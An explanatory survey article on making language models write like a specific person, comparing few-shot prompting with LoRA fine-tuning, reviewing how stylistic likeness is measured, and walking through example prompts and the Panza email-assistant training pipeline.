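# Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning for matching one person's vocabulary and style, and the risk of knowledge loss

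## What do prompting and fine-tuning change, and how is likeness to a person measured?

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Its default style is fluent but rather generic, and people who use one to draft emails, blog posts or reports often want something that sounds more like them. The two standard ways to get this are few-shot prompting, which means putting a few samples of the person's writing into the model's input along with the request, and fine-tuning, which means training the model further on that writing. Prompting is quick and leaves the model unchanged, while fine-tuning takes more work and alters the model, sometimes making it lose abilities it had before. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

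Researchers measure likeness to a person in at least six ways that often give conflicting results, so it is hard to say how well prompting or fine-tuning works.

### What each method changes

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token it could write next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that developers set during training and that store what the model has learned. They also depend on the context, which is everything in the current input, including instructions, pasted documents and the words the model has already written. Suppose someone opens most emails with "Right, quick one". An ordinary model gives "Right" a low probability as the first word of an email, and prompting and fine-tuning are both ways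 to raise that probability.

Few-shot prompting makes a model's output more like a person's writing by adding samples of that writing to the input, without changing the model's weights. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test on everyday authors, in which each model received five texts by one author and a short summary of a new text to write in that author's style. The effect disappears when the samples are removed, so the same model can serve someone else on the next request. However, the samples take up room in the input on every request, and a person with years of writing has to choose which to include. Many systems use retrieval to search the person's stored texts and add only those most relevant to the request.

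Fine-tuning works on the weights. The training program goes through the person's writing token by token, and at each position it compares the model's probabilities with the token the person actually wrote. It then adjusts the weights so as to reduce the loss

−Σ log p(next token | text so far),

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the training text. If the model gave the person's actual word a probability of 0.02, that word adds 3.9 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If training lifts the probability to 0.2, the word adds only 1.6. Over thousands of tokens the person's habits become the model's likely choices, and the prompt no longer needs to contain any samples.

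*Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts fine-tuning and prompting by whether the model's error is computed. Fine-tuning computes the gap between the model's prediction and the author's real next token, and corrects for it. Prompting with samples only conditions the model on them, without computing that gap. This is a decent reason to expect a closer fit from fine-tuning, though not a conclusive one. Fine-tuning also carries a risk, because the loss treats all tokens alike and so rewards learning facts, such as the name of the author's sister, as much as learning style, such as a fondness for semicolons.

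Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each person ends up needing a complete copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much cheaper version, low-rank adaptation. A model keeps its weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and learns a correction to it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The number r, called the rank, is small and is chosen by whoever runs the training. The constant α sets the weight of the correction. B starts as all zeros, so W' initially equals W, and training changes only A and B.

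*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of values LoRA trains for one matrix as the rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which holds 16,777,216 values, LoRA at rank 16 trains only 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 values, or 0.78% as many. The trained A and B matrices form an adapter, a small file that an operator can keep for each person and switch on or off. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the adapter to 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model. A hundred adapted versions then needed about 354 gigabytes of storage, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

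A small adapter can still make a large change to the model. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, so every number in W' can differ from its counterpart in W. The low rank restricts the pattern of the change but not its size.

### Vocabulary, style and facts

A user who asks a model to "write like me" may mainly want it to match their vocabulary, match their style or get their personal facts right, and a draft can succeed at any of these and fail at the others. Vocabulary includes the names of colleagues and products, trade jargon and favourite words. Style covers sentence length, punctuation, tone and structure. Personal facts include where the user works or what they promised a client in March.

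A word list works well for vocabulary. The user can write "say customers, never clients" in the instructions and check whether the model obeyed with a simple text search. A word list does very little for style, because the words that carry style are mostly words that everybody uses. People differ in how often they use those words and how they arrange them, such as whether they open sentences with "but" or how long their sentences run. Among the fifty bloggers studied in *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026), average sentence length ranged from 8.4 to 24.1 words, a difference that a word list can't convey. Most people also can't describe their own habits well enough to write them down as rules, which is the main argument for giving a model samples. Matching a person's style does not make a sentence true. Facts change from month to month, and a model can look them up in a document.

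Training on an author's raw text teaches a model names along with style, and one experiment tried to separate the two. Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, trained LoRA adapters on the books of ten authors and, in some runs, excluded people's names from the loss so that the model wasn't trained to predict them. They then gave the models prompts likely to elicit a name. Excluding names from the loss reduced the share of names that came from the training books from 50% to 23% with the P. G. Wodehouse adapter, and from 61% to 45% with the Jane Austen adapter.

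The paper describes the effect of masking on style as minimal, but its measures disagree for Austen. A classifier trained to tell the ten authors apart assigned every text to Austen without masking, but only 76% with masking. Yet on direct counts of word choice and surface features, the masked model's output was closer to Austen's own prose, with the error in word choice falling from 7.72 to 4.62. A plausible explanation is that the classifier had partly been recognising characters' names. If so, the drop to 76% reflects a flaw in the measurement rather than a loss of style.

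### Classifiers of authorship, and the problem of topic

That classifier performed authorship attribution, which means picking the most likely author from a fixed list. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) defines authorship verification as determining whether the same author wrote two texts. To score an imitation, researchers train an attribution classifier on human writing and then run it on the language model's output. The imitation counts as successful if the classifier picks the target person as the author.

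These classifiers are fairly accurate on human text. Wang and colleagues trained verification models that were right 88% to 91% of the time, depending on the genre. Their attribution models ranked the true author in the top five of 50 to 150 candidates in 80% to 96% of cases.

Classifiers can mistake topic for style because each person tends to write about the same things. A classifier can identify a sailing blogger by the word "jib" without having learned anything about how the blogger writes. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) discusses this error as topic confusion. In the control condition of the study by Wang and colleagues, the models got the summary of a news article but no sample of the journalist's writing to imitate. Because journalists have regular beats, the attribution models still placed the right one in the top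 five for 84% to 88% of the resulting texts, compared with 10% for random guessing among fifty journalists.

*Style or Content?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a classifier can rely on content instead of style. The study trained classifiers to tell apart two English translations of the Bible, which put the same content in different styles. A classifier trained on different passages from each translation scored 94.9% when the test passages also differed, but only 55.3%, barely better than chance, when it was tested on the same passages from both. A classifier trained on the same passages from both translations scored about 87% on either test. So a classifier can learn style if it can't use content to tell the training texts apart.

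Researchers can guard against this shortcut by testing on topics absent from the training data, though *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* warns that topics with different labels can still overlap, which lets the classifier keep using the shortcut. *FAVoR* (2026) applies a stricter control by drawing its wrong-author comparison texts from the same topic as the right author's. Other defences change what the classifier learns. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) relies on style embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the styles are similar. One of them, StyleDistance, was trained on pairs of near-paraphrases that have roughly the same meaning but differ in style.

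Another widely used embedding is LUAR, trained on millions of Reddit posts for authorship verification. Its similarity scores can only be interpreted against reference points. In Sawant's blog data, groups of five posts by the same author had an average similarity of 0.756, and groups by different authors 0.626. The machine-written imitations scored around 0.5, so they were less similar to their targets than different bloggers were to each other. LUAR may be reacting in part to machine writing as such. Sawant argues against this because LUAR could still sort the machine texts by the author they imitated. That is a fair point, but texts modelled on the same blogger also tend to share subjects, which could help LUAR sort them. LUAR is also more accurate with larger samples. It ranked a same-author pair above a different-author pair 96% of the time with five posts on each side, but only 76%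 of the time with one.

Another option is to average several classifiers, as *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) does with six. Averaging reduces the effect of any one classifier's quirks. But four of the six use the same method that the paper proposes for imitation, so they are not really independent checks on it.

### Counting features, and counting shared words

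Stylometric distance is an older alternative. It measures how far a text is from the person's usual profile, using features such as function words ("the", "of", "but"), punctuation marks and sentence lengths. Anyone can inspect these features, which is an advantage over a neural classifier. Using such profiles, Wang and colleagues matched human texts to the right author between 69% and 82% of the time.

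Cruder measures of likeness can fail completely. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (Sawant, 2026), a second paper on the same blog experiment, reports the similarity of function-word frequencies. Texts by the same author scored 0.742 and texts by different authors scored 0.695. A model given no information about the author scored 0.741, so by this measure it matched the real person.

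ROUGE, which *ROUGE* (2004) introduced for grading automatic summaries, measures the overlap between a generated text and a reference text on a scale from 0 to 1. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization and Fake News Detection* (2019) defines recall as the number of shared words divided by the length of the reference, and precision as that number divided by the length of the generated text. If the person wrote "Honestly, the train was late again" and the model wrote "The train was late again today", they share five of six words and ROUGE-1 is 0.83, even though the model left out "honestly", the only word that suggests a personal style.

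ROUGE can also underrate a good text for using different words from the reference, as *ROUGE 2.0* (2018) points out about summaries. What a high score means depends on the reference. If the reference is the text the person really wrote on the subject, high overlap is supposed to be good. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* instead compares the output with the style sample, where high overlap means the model has been copying.

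Despite this, ROUGE is the standard score for *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for personalised language models that much later work relies on. LaMP has seven tasks. Three are classification tasks, such as predicting how many stars a person would give a product. In the other four, the model writes a news headline, the title of a research paper, the subject line of an email, or a tweet. Each item contains an input, what the person wrote, and a profile of that person's earlier work. For headlines, the input is the article and the profile holds the journalist's earlier articles with their headlines. For tweets, as *PROPER* (2025) describes, the input is a normalised version of a tweet and the model has to recover the original. Researchers can split the data by user, to test on people who are new to the model, or by date, to test on a known person's later writing. The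 emails come from a private collection, and later papers such as *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) use the six public tasks.

LaMP provides weak evidence about style, though it is convenient and Zhang and colleagues were still using its headlines, titles and tweets in August 2026. A headline has perhaps ten words, and the input determines most of them. In the original LaMP results on new users, a small model fine-tuned for the tweet task scored 0.509 on ROUGE-1 without any information about the person, and the best personalised version scored 0.528. Most of the score comes from repeating the content of the tweet. Any contribution from personal style is limited to the 0.019 gain, which also includes the effect of any names and facts the profile supplied.

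### Other models, human readers and AI detectors

Because counting words is unsatisfying, many researchers ask another language model to rate the likeness. Sawant had a judging model read ten posts by each blogger, write down five traits of style as yes-or-no questions, and check the imitations against them. Imitations written from a model-made profile of the author's style matched 54% of the traits, while the author's own posts matched 43%. A sound measure of likeness would not rate an imitation above the original. This probably happened because the profile and the questions both listed features that language models tend to pick out, so the test was checking whether the imitation followed its instructions. The judging model also produced largely different lists of traits when it repeated the exercise for the same author.

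Sawant also used the judging model to assess whether the same person could have written both the imitation and a real post. The result depended heavily on the wording of the writing task. A model with no samples of the author passed 22% of the time when prompted with a neutral summary of the post, and 50% of the time when prompted with the post's real first sentence. That one leaked sentence raised the pass rate more than any personalisation method in the study did.

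*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares the automatic measures on the same task. Each measure is used to pick which of two candidate texts is closer in style to a reference text. In one version, people wrote both candidates in the same genre, and one was by the author of the reference. In the other, a model wrote both, one with a sample of the author's writing and one without. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

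| Measure | Human texts: picked the same author | Machine texts: picked the personalised one |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 69.5% | 61.3% |
| StyleDistance embedding | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 80.7% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 26.3% | 41.8% |

ROUGE did about as well as an embedding designed for style, although shared topics may have helped it. The large judging model did best and the small one did much worse than chance, so a language model's rating is hard to interpret without knowing which model gave it. The three better measures also did worse on machine-written text, which is the kind they are needed for. Some of that drop may have come from poor imitations, since a model given a writing sample doesn't always use it well.

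Human readers can judge whether a text matches a particular person's style. In *Extensible Prompts for Language Models on Zero-shot Language Style Customization* (2022), the researchers took the usual precautions. They pooled the outputs of all the methods, removed the labels, and had two of four graduate students score each text 0, 0.5 or 1 for whether it was in the particular user's style. Hiding the source stops raters from favouring a method, but they still don't know the person. A stranger who has read a few posts may give a high score to a text that exaggerates the person's most obvious habit, while a friend would recognise it as a caricature. Four raters are also a small panel.

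AI-text detectors judge only whether a person or a machine wrote a text, so a text can pass as human without resembling a particular person's writing. Detectors have become very good at this task. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged none of 9,687 human ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple prompt, caught the same share and wrongly flagged one. Detectors can also be better at catching one model's text than another's. When Wang and colleagues used an earlier detector, GPTZero, it classified 0.5% of GPT-4o's imitation blog posts as human, compared with 19% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. They suspected that GPTZero was better tuned to GPT models.

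The strongest models can now sometimes name the author of a text. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments from the text alone. This ability could be used to check an imitation, but only when the model was trained on the imitated person's writing. Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly older model, could not name the writer of any of 91 stories by people unknown to it, and most people who want help with their emails are also unknown to the models.

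These flawed measures also agree little with one another. Across the 1,000 texts in Sawant's experiment, the correlations between LUAR, the trait ratings and the function-word score were all below 0.07. One prompting method clearly scored highest on the trait ratings, but all the methods scored about the same on LUAR. Jangra and colleagues found that combining several different measures by vote worked better than relying on any single one.

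## How well do a few writing samples in the prompt work?

A few samples make a model's writing measurably more like the person's, but seldom enough for it to pass as theirs. Business emails and news reports look like exceptions, though part of the apparent success comes from subject matter. Tests on newer models show little sign that the gap has closed, and more elaborate prompting helps only somewhat.

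### Five samples against none

Wang and colleagues compared five samples with none for 400 ordinary authors: 150 employees of the energy company Enron (emails), 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 Reuters journalists. GPT-4.1 first summarised about 40,000 of their texts, and each imitating model then wrote every text afresh from its summary and five randomly chosen samples. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, and the first four also wrote everything without samples. These are the results for GPT-4o, with the real texts for comparison:

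| Kind of text | Verified as the author's, no samples | Verified, five samples | Author in top five, no samples | Author in top five, five samples | Author in top five, real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93% | 95% | 84% | 87% | 95% |
| Emails | 85% | 96% | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Reddit posts | 57% | 64% | 19% | 27% | 90% |
| Blog posts | 8% | 19% | 17% | 39% | 96% |

The verifier's score for emails was 96% with samples, but it was already 85% when the model had seen none of the person's writing and so couldn't be imitating it. The verifier must have been responding largely to something else. It compared each imitation with the email that the summary came from, and two emails about the same gas contract have a lot in common whoever wrote them. The samples account for at most 11 points. Attribution gives better evidence that they helped, since the share of emails with the right author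 in the top five rose from 29% to 60%, though some of that could come from colleagues' names and sign-offs that the model picked up from the samples.

The imitations of blog posts mostly failed. All six models scored between 17% and 21% on verification, and the attribution models identified the right blogger for 39% of GPT-4o's posts, compared with 96% of the real ones. Wang and colleagues put this down to blog writing being informal and varied. That seems right, because business emails and news reports follow conventions that a model already knows, so it has less to imitate.

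### Which samples, and how many

Wang and colleagues also tested several ways of choosing the samples, using three of the models and a subset of 160 authors. Going from two samples to ten changed all their measures very little. Hundreds of samples might still help, since ten of these emails come to only about 3,000 words and current models accept far longer prompts, but this result gives little reason to expect it.

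Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made attribution worse. The share of emails with the right author in the top five fell from 69% to 36%, and for blog posts it fell from 44% to 22%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such samples show too little of the author's stylistic range. However, the match to each author's stylometric profile barely changed. About 83% of the blog imitations were closest to the right person's profile under either method. Attribution may therefore have fallen because the samples contained fewer topical clues, since five random emails mention more of a person's usual colleagues and projects than five emails about one deal.

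Using samples about as long as the new text left authorship attribution roughly unchanged but lowered the match to the stylometric profile, from 83% to 69% on blogs.

The researchers also tried giving the model the opening of the real text, using the first 50 words or the first fifth, whichever was shorter. The detector GPTZero then classified 22% of the blog posts as human, up from 9%, even though it checked only the part the model had written. Attribution didn't improve similarly, and for emails it fell from 69% to about 60%. If a user writes the first two sentences of an email and lets the model finish, the result may therefore sound less like a machine but no more like the user.

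### Newer models

All six of those models are now out of date. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) reports a similar test of six models available at the turn of 2026. Each model received three Amazon reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and was asked to review a product from a different category in the same style. An imitation counted as a success if its LUAR embedding was closer to the samples than the cut-off that best separates reviews by the same person from reviews by different people. The 100 reviewers were the most consistent writers among 2,144 candidates, which should have made the task easier.

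Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. On average, their reviews differed more from the samples than two different people's reviews differed from each other.

Gemini's lead came mostly from copying. With each of two prompts, its reviews contained around 700 sentences copied exactly from the samples, even though one prompt explicitly forbade copying. When Gupta and Ishihara split each person's real reviews into two groups, they found only 58 exact matches between the groups. Gemini also reused sentences with a word or two changed, such as replacing "Fitbit" with "the developers" in a complaint about convincing Fitbit to add a feature.

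Most of the other models had the opposite problem, generally reusing fewer of a reviewer's phrases than the reviewer did. Pet phrases are part of how people write, so a blanket ban on copying may remove some of the style along with the plagiarism.

Some people were also easier to imitate than others. The best predictor was how consistently the person wrote from one review to the next. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference.

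Verification rates from the two studies aren't comparable, because Gupta and Ishihara used a different measure and removed the help of a shared subject. Their low figures therefore don't mean that models have got worse, but they don't show the gap closing either. Nor does Sawant's experiment with Qwen 3 32B, a smaller open model. Five sample posts raised the average LUAR similarity to the real blogger only from 0.484 to 0.508, a difference within the margin of error. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

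### Why models drift back to a generic style

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further to give answers that people rate highly. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, argue that this aligns the model with the collective voice of many people and makes its writing generic. Such training gives little reward to a habit that one reader in fifty enjoys. When a user pastes five emails into the prompt, those samples have to work against a preference for safe, tidy prose that is already in the model's weights.

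The model's own output probably makes this worse. A bland opening sentence makes a bland second sentence more likely, and each new sentence is further from the samples.

Cho and colleagues found the drift in particular words. Even with samples of students' emails and essays in the prompt, GPT-4o still relied on "additionally" and "therefore". Giving a model the person's own notes doesn't prevent the drift either. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people supplied bullet points for texts such as an apology letter, and a model turned them into drafts. Drafts for the same person were no more alike in style than drafts for different people. The model wasn't told to imitate anyone, so this shows only that style doesn't carry over by itself.

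The generic style also differs between companies. The detectors used by Desai and colleagues described GPT models as hedging their claims and relying on aphorisms, Claude models as having a dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini models as piling up adjectives and clichés. Such habits persist when the models imitate people. Gupta and Ishihara trained simple classifiers on word counts to identify which of the six models, or a human, had written each review. The classifiers were right about 87% of the time, even though each model was imitating a hundred different people.

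### Style descriptions and retrieved texts

One response is to describe the style in words so that the model doesn't have to infer it. In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026) had a model use four of a person's texts to fill in a checklist of 28 aspects of style, including hedging, punctuation, openings and use of lists. Each entry describes a pattern with supporting quotations, and most also list habits to avoid. The researchers then tested the completed checklists on paper abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts, using GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast.

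A model that saw only the profile did worse than one that saw only the samples in all 27 comparisons (three models, three kinds of text and three measures of word overlap). Part of that gap may come from content, since samples supply content as well as style. But the judging model also gave the profile-only texts lower marks for vocabulary in every setting. The profile-only texts did better on formatting in most settings, presumably because "one unbroken paragraph" is an easy rule to follow. In Sawant's blog experiment, a profile scored about the same as five samples on LUAR and slightly higher on function words, though that difference was too small to mean much. So a profile can help with layout, but there is little sign that it captures the rest of a person's style better than samples do.

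The profile was more useful for revising a draft. Patel and colleagues had the model write a draft from the samples, then revise it twice using both the samples and the profile. This beat a basic prompt with the same samples in 25 of 27 comparisons, by 10% on average. A single prompt that asked the model to work out the author's style silently, write a draft and check it against the samples achieved most of that gain. But when Cho and colleagues asked models to analyse the style before writing, Claude 3 Sonnet did about as well as with the samples alone, and GPT-4o did worse.

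A description of a writer's style can also present a tendency as a strict rule. In Patel and colleagues' study, one profile based on four impersonal abstracts included an instruction to avoid personal pronouns, but the author's next abstract began its main claim with "we propose".

In this study, retrieving the four most relevant texts beat using four random ones in all 27 comparisons of word overlap. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose same-topic samples lowered attribution. The two studies used different texts and models, but their different measures probably explain much of the conflict. Someone's earlier review of a similar camera contains words that their next camera review will need, so it raises word overlap whether or not the style improves. The judging model in Patel and colleagues' study also rated output from retrieved samples higher for style, but by only 0.02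 to 0.26 points on a five-point scale, and it compared the output with the real text, which rewards shared content. A sensible compromise is to include one or two relevant texts for their terminology and several on other subjects for the voice.

### Corrections and trial-error-explain prompting

People who use a model regularly tend to build up a list of corrections, such as never writing "utilise", using no exclamation marks and not apologising. These corrections fix the specific faults they cover, but general rules do much less. Cho and colleagues tested a method that automatically rewrites its own instructions to improve a style score. The final instructions contained sensible advice, such as using simple sentences and easy vocabulary. But when GPT-4o compared the resulting text with real text by the author being imitated, it judged the real text closer to the author's style every time.

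Their own method, trial-error-explain prompting, builds corrections out of the model's actual mistakes. It needs a handful of the person's texts (seven in their experiment) and works as follows:

1. Set aside one of the person's texts and ask the model to do the same writing task, with some of the other texts as samples.
2. Show the model its attempt next to the real text, and have it explain how the styles differ and judge whether the attempt is good enough.
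3. If it isn't, add the attempt to the prompt as a bad example, together with the explanation and the real text.
4. Repeat for each of the person's texts, several times over, and keep the version of the prompt that does best on texts held back for checking.

All this happens once, in advance. Afterwards the user has a long prompt that works in a single call.

The tests covered ten students, who had written emails and essays, and ten journalists. On the students' texts, GPT-4o's output beat the real text 21% of the time with plain samples and 31% with the new method. Claude 3 Sonnet's output went from 43.5% to 54.5%. Without the explanations, about three quarters of the improvement disappeared, so bad examples alone help little. With the full method, GPT-4o used "honestly" and "so why" more often and "additionally" less often.

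These numbers probably overstate how well the method works. A judge that picks the imitation over the real writing more than half the time may be rewarding an exaggerated version of the style. Cho and colleagues also chose the writers whom the judge could recognise most reliably, who probably have the most consistent styles. A prompt built with one model worked badly in the other, so changing models means rebuilding the prompt. Smaller models tended to imitate the bad examples.

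### A worked prompt

Most people won't automate this, but they can do a version of it by hand. Suppose Dana, an invented events manager, opens most of her emails with "Right, quick one" and needs to tell a customer that the caterer has dropped out. Her prompt might be:

> Study how I write in these three emails, then write one in my style.
>
> Email 1, to a supplier: "Right, quick one. The chairs came but eleven of them wobble. Can you swap them before Thursday? I'd rather not have a guest on the floor."
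>
> Email 2, to a colleague: "Right, quick one. Nobody's booked the van. I'll do it, but tell me the pick-up time by lunch or we're all carrying tables."
>
> Email 3, to a customer: "Bad news about the marquee. The ground's too soft and the firm won't put it up. I've held the barn for you till Friday, no charge. Ring me if you want to see it."
>
> Here is a draft I rejected: "I hope you are well. Unfortunately, due to unforeseen circumstances, the band will be unable to attend."
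>
> I rejected it because I give bad news in the first line, say what caused it, and then say what I've already done about it. I never write "unfortunately".
>
> I write "customers", never "clients", and "ring me", never "reach out".
>
> Your task is to tell Mr Okafor that Saturday's caterer has cancelled because their oven failed. I've found another one with the same menu for £40 more. I need a yes by noon on Wednesday.
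>
> Take facts only from the task. You can use my usual phrases where I would use them, but don't reuse names, dates or events from the samples. Check the draft against my emails, fix anything I wouldn't write, and send back only the email.

The third sample matters most because it shows that Dana drops her usual opening when the news is bad. A rule saying "open with 'Right, quick one'" would have put a breezy greeting on a cancellation. The three emails cover different subjects, in line with Wang and colleagues' results, and the rejected draft with its explanation is a single round of trial-error-explain. The last paragraph allows stock phrases but forbids the wholesale copying seen in Gemini 3 Pro. It also separates facts from style, since personal material in a prompt can introduce factual errors. Each part has some evidence behind it, but the combination is only a reasonable starting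 point, and Dana would need to add corrections as new faults appear.

OpenAI has been testing a ChatGPT feature, Writing Style, that would spare users some of this work. On 4 September 2026 a user on X posted a screenshot of it asking for access to the user's messages, documents and email. Only some users had the feature at that point. According to the description quoted by the technology site Stuff, ChatGPT can "write in your voice by referencing examples from your connected apps". "Referencing examples" suggests that the feature relies on samples of the user's writing, but it isn't clear from the phrase how ChatGPT chooses or uses them.

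## How is a model fine-tuned on one person's writing?

Fine-tuning would let Dana replace her long prompt with a one-line request. The training can take less than an hour on one graphics card, and preparing the texts is most of the work. An email assistant called Panza needed only about 75 of a person's emails to write drafts that acquaintances usually found credible. Its tests were small, though, and later experiments with other kinds of writing had mixed results.

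### Collecting and splitting the texts

The training texts should be the person's own and of the kind the model will write, since a lawyer's contracts reveal little about how the lawyer writes emails. Cleaning emails means deleting quoted replies, forwarded messages, automatic signatures and anything a colleague or chatbot drafted, because the training program treats all remaining text as the person's writing.

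PDFs need more cleaning. In *Small Is Enough*, Chakravorty (2026) trained adapters on one researcher's scientific papers. The cleaning program rejoined hyphenated words, removed citation markers and captions, and dropped paragraphs that looked like tables or were full of mathematics. About 36 papers yielded 487 usable paragraphs. Some papers had co-authors, so the cleaned paragraphs weren't purely one person's prose.

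The next step is to set aside a validation set, which is used to decide when to stop training, and a test set, which stays untouched until the end. Related texts have to go in the same set. Suppose Dana sends the same reminder every month with a new date. If March's reminder is in the training set and April's is in the test set, the model can do well on the test by copying. Liu and colleagues, who adapted LLaMA-2 to ten authors, avoided this problem by putting each book entirely in one set.

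### Turning an email into a training pair

A person's sent emails don't come with the instructions a user would give a model to write them. Training on the emails alone teaches a model to continue a text in the person's style, but users want it to follow instructions. In instruction back-translation, a language model reads each finished text and writes an instruction that the text would answer. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used this method to turn web pages into training data for general assistants. The method suits imitation well because only the instructions are machine-written, and the model learns to produce the person's own text.

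Suppose Dana's sent folder contains this:

> Right, quick one. Priya, the florist can't get peonies till the 14th. I've gone for roses, same price. Shout by noon if you hate roses.
>
> Dana
>
> Dana Marsh, Events Manager. Please think before you print.
>
> On Tuesday, Priya wrote: Are the flowers sorted?

Cleaning removes the last two lines. A language model then receives the rest, with a request like the one Panza uses, which asks for an imperative summary of at most three sentences that keeps the relevant information without copying the email. It might return:

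> Write an email to Priya saying that the florist can't supply peonies until the 14th, that you have ordered roses at the same price, and that any objection has to reach you by noon.

This instruction and the cleaned email make one training pair. The instruction contains the facts but none of Dana's phrasing, so the model learns to supply the phrasing. If the instruction left out the 14th, the model would learn to invent dates. If it specified the opening "Right, quick one", the model would learn to write that only on request.

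Such slips do happen, as in *Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024), where one of the printed machine-written instructions includes "sign off with a warm closing", although the model should learn habits like sign-offs for itself. With plenty of data, a filter can remove bad pairs. In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024), Li and colleagues had a model score each pair from 1 to 5 and kept only the fives. Panza skips this step because one person's emails are too few to throw any away, so it makes sense to read through the pairs by hand.

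Other kinds of writing need slightly different pairs. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes cutting novelists' books into passages of 250 to 650 words and pairing each with a description of its content. To build a tool that rewrites AI-edited text, Chakravorty had three small language models paraphrase each of the researcher's paragraphs, then trained the adapter to turn the paraphrases back into the originals.

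### Training, stopping and testing

The training program now works through the pairs and adjusts the LoRA adapter. It should compute the loss only on the person's words, because including the instructions would also train the adapter to write like the model that produced them.

One pass through all the pairs is an epoch. In early epochs, the model mostly learns habits that recur across many emails. In later ones, it increasingly memorises particular emails, which lowers the training loss but doesn't help it predict new text. As this happens, the loss on the validation set levels off and then rises. The usual rule is to stop training at that point and keep the version with the lowest validation loss.

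Chakravorty trained models of four sizes for three epochs each. The largest had 7 billion weights, and its loss on held-out paragraphs rose from 1.33 after the first epoch to 1.43 after the third. This means the typical probability it gave the researcher's actual next token fell from about 26% to 24%, so by this measure its training should have stopped after one epoch. The loss of the smallest model, which had half a billion weights, stayed at 1.66.

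But validation loss is only a guide. Nicolicioiu and colleagues instead used BLEU to choose the number of epochs, and settled on five for adapters. BLEU is a score that counts the runs of one to four words that the generated email shares with the real one.

In the final test, the model follows the test set's instructions, and someone who knows the person compares the results with the real emails. It's also worth searching the output for sentences from the training set and checking every fact against the instruction. The unadapted model should do the same tasks with a few samples in its prompt, to show whether the training was worth doing. Chakravorty's study lacks this comparison.

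### Panza

Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested Panza on nine people with between 150 and 742 emails each, using 80% of the emails for training. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Fully fine-tuning a model of about this size takes more than 60 gigabytes of graphics memory. Training an adapter took less than 24 gigabytes, and compressing the weights reduced that to under 15, which fits on a free Google Colab machine. The finished model ran on a MacBook Pro and wrote an average email in about six seconds.

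Their preferred adapter, RoSA, adds sparse changes to individual weights on top of LoRA's low-rank correction. It did better than plain LoRA on average, but most of its advantage in matching style came from two of the five people with published results.

Panza measured style with MAUVE, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely a set of generated texts matches a set of real ones. Each person's model scored between 0.6 and 1.0 against that person's held-out emails and close to 0 against anyone else's. All the models had similar BLEU scores on a given person's emails, which suggests that BLEU mostly measured content. GPT-4o, with a person's entire training set of emails in its prompt, scored below 0.01 on MAUVE for both people tested, while Panza scored 0.96 and 0.93. But the unadapted Llama model also scored almost 0 for everyone, so MAUVE can't show how far any of these prompted models were from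 a person's style.

The tests with people are more informative, though small:

- Six people trained Panza on their own email and rated its drafts from 1 (useless) to 3 (ready to send with minor changes). The average was 2.65, compared with 2.10 for the unadapted model with retrieved emails in its prompt. On a fixed set of everyday requests, two of the six preferred the unadapted model.
- Raters who knew two of the authors matched those authors' drafts to the right person 64% of the time. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%. However, the raters usually recognised the other two options, a stranger's model and the unadapted one, which often left a choice between two people. Random guessing would then be right half the time.
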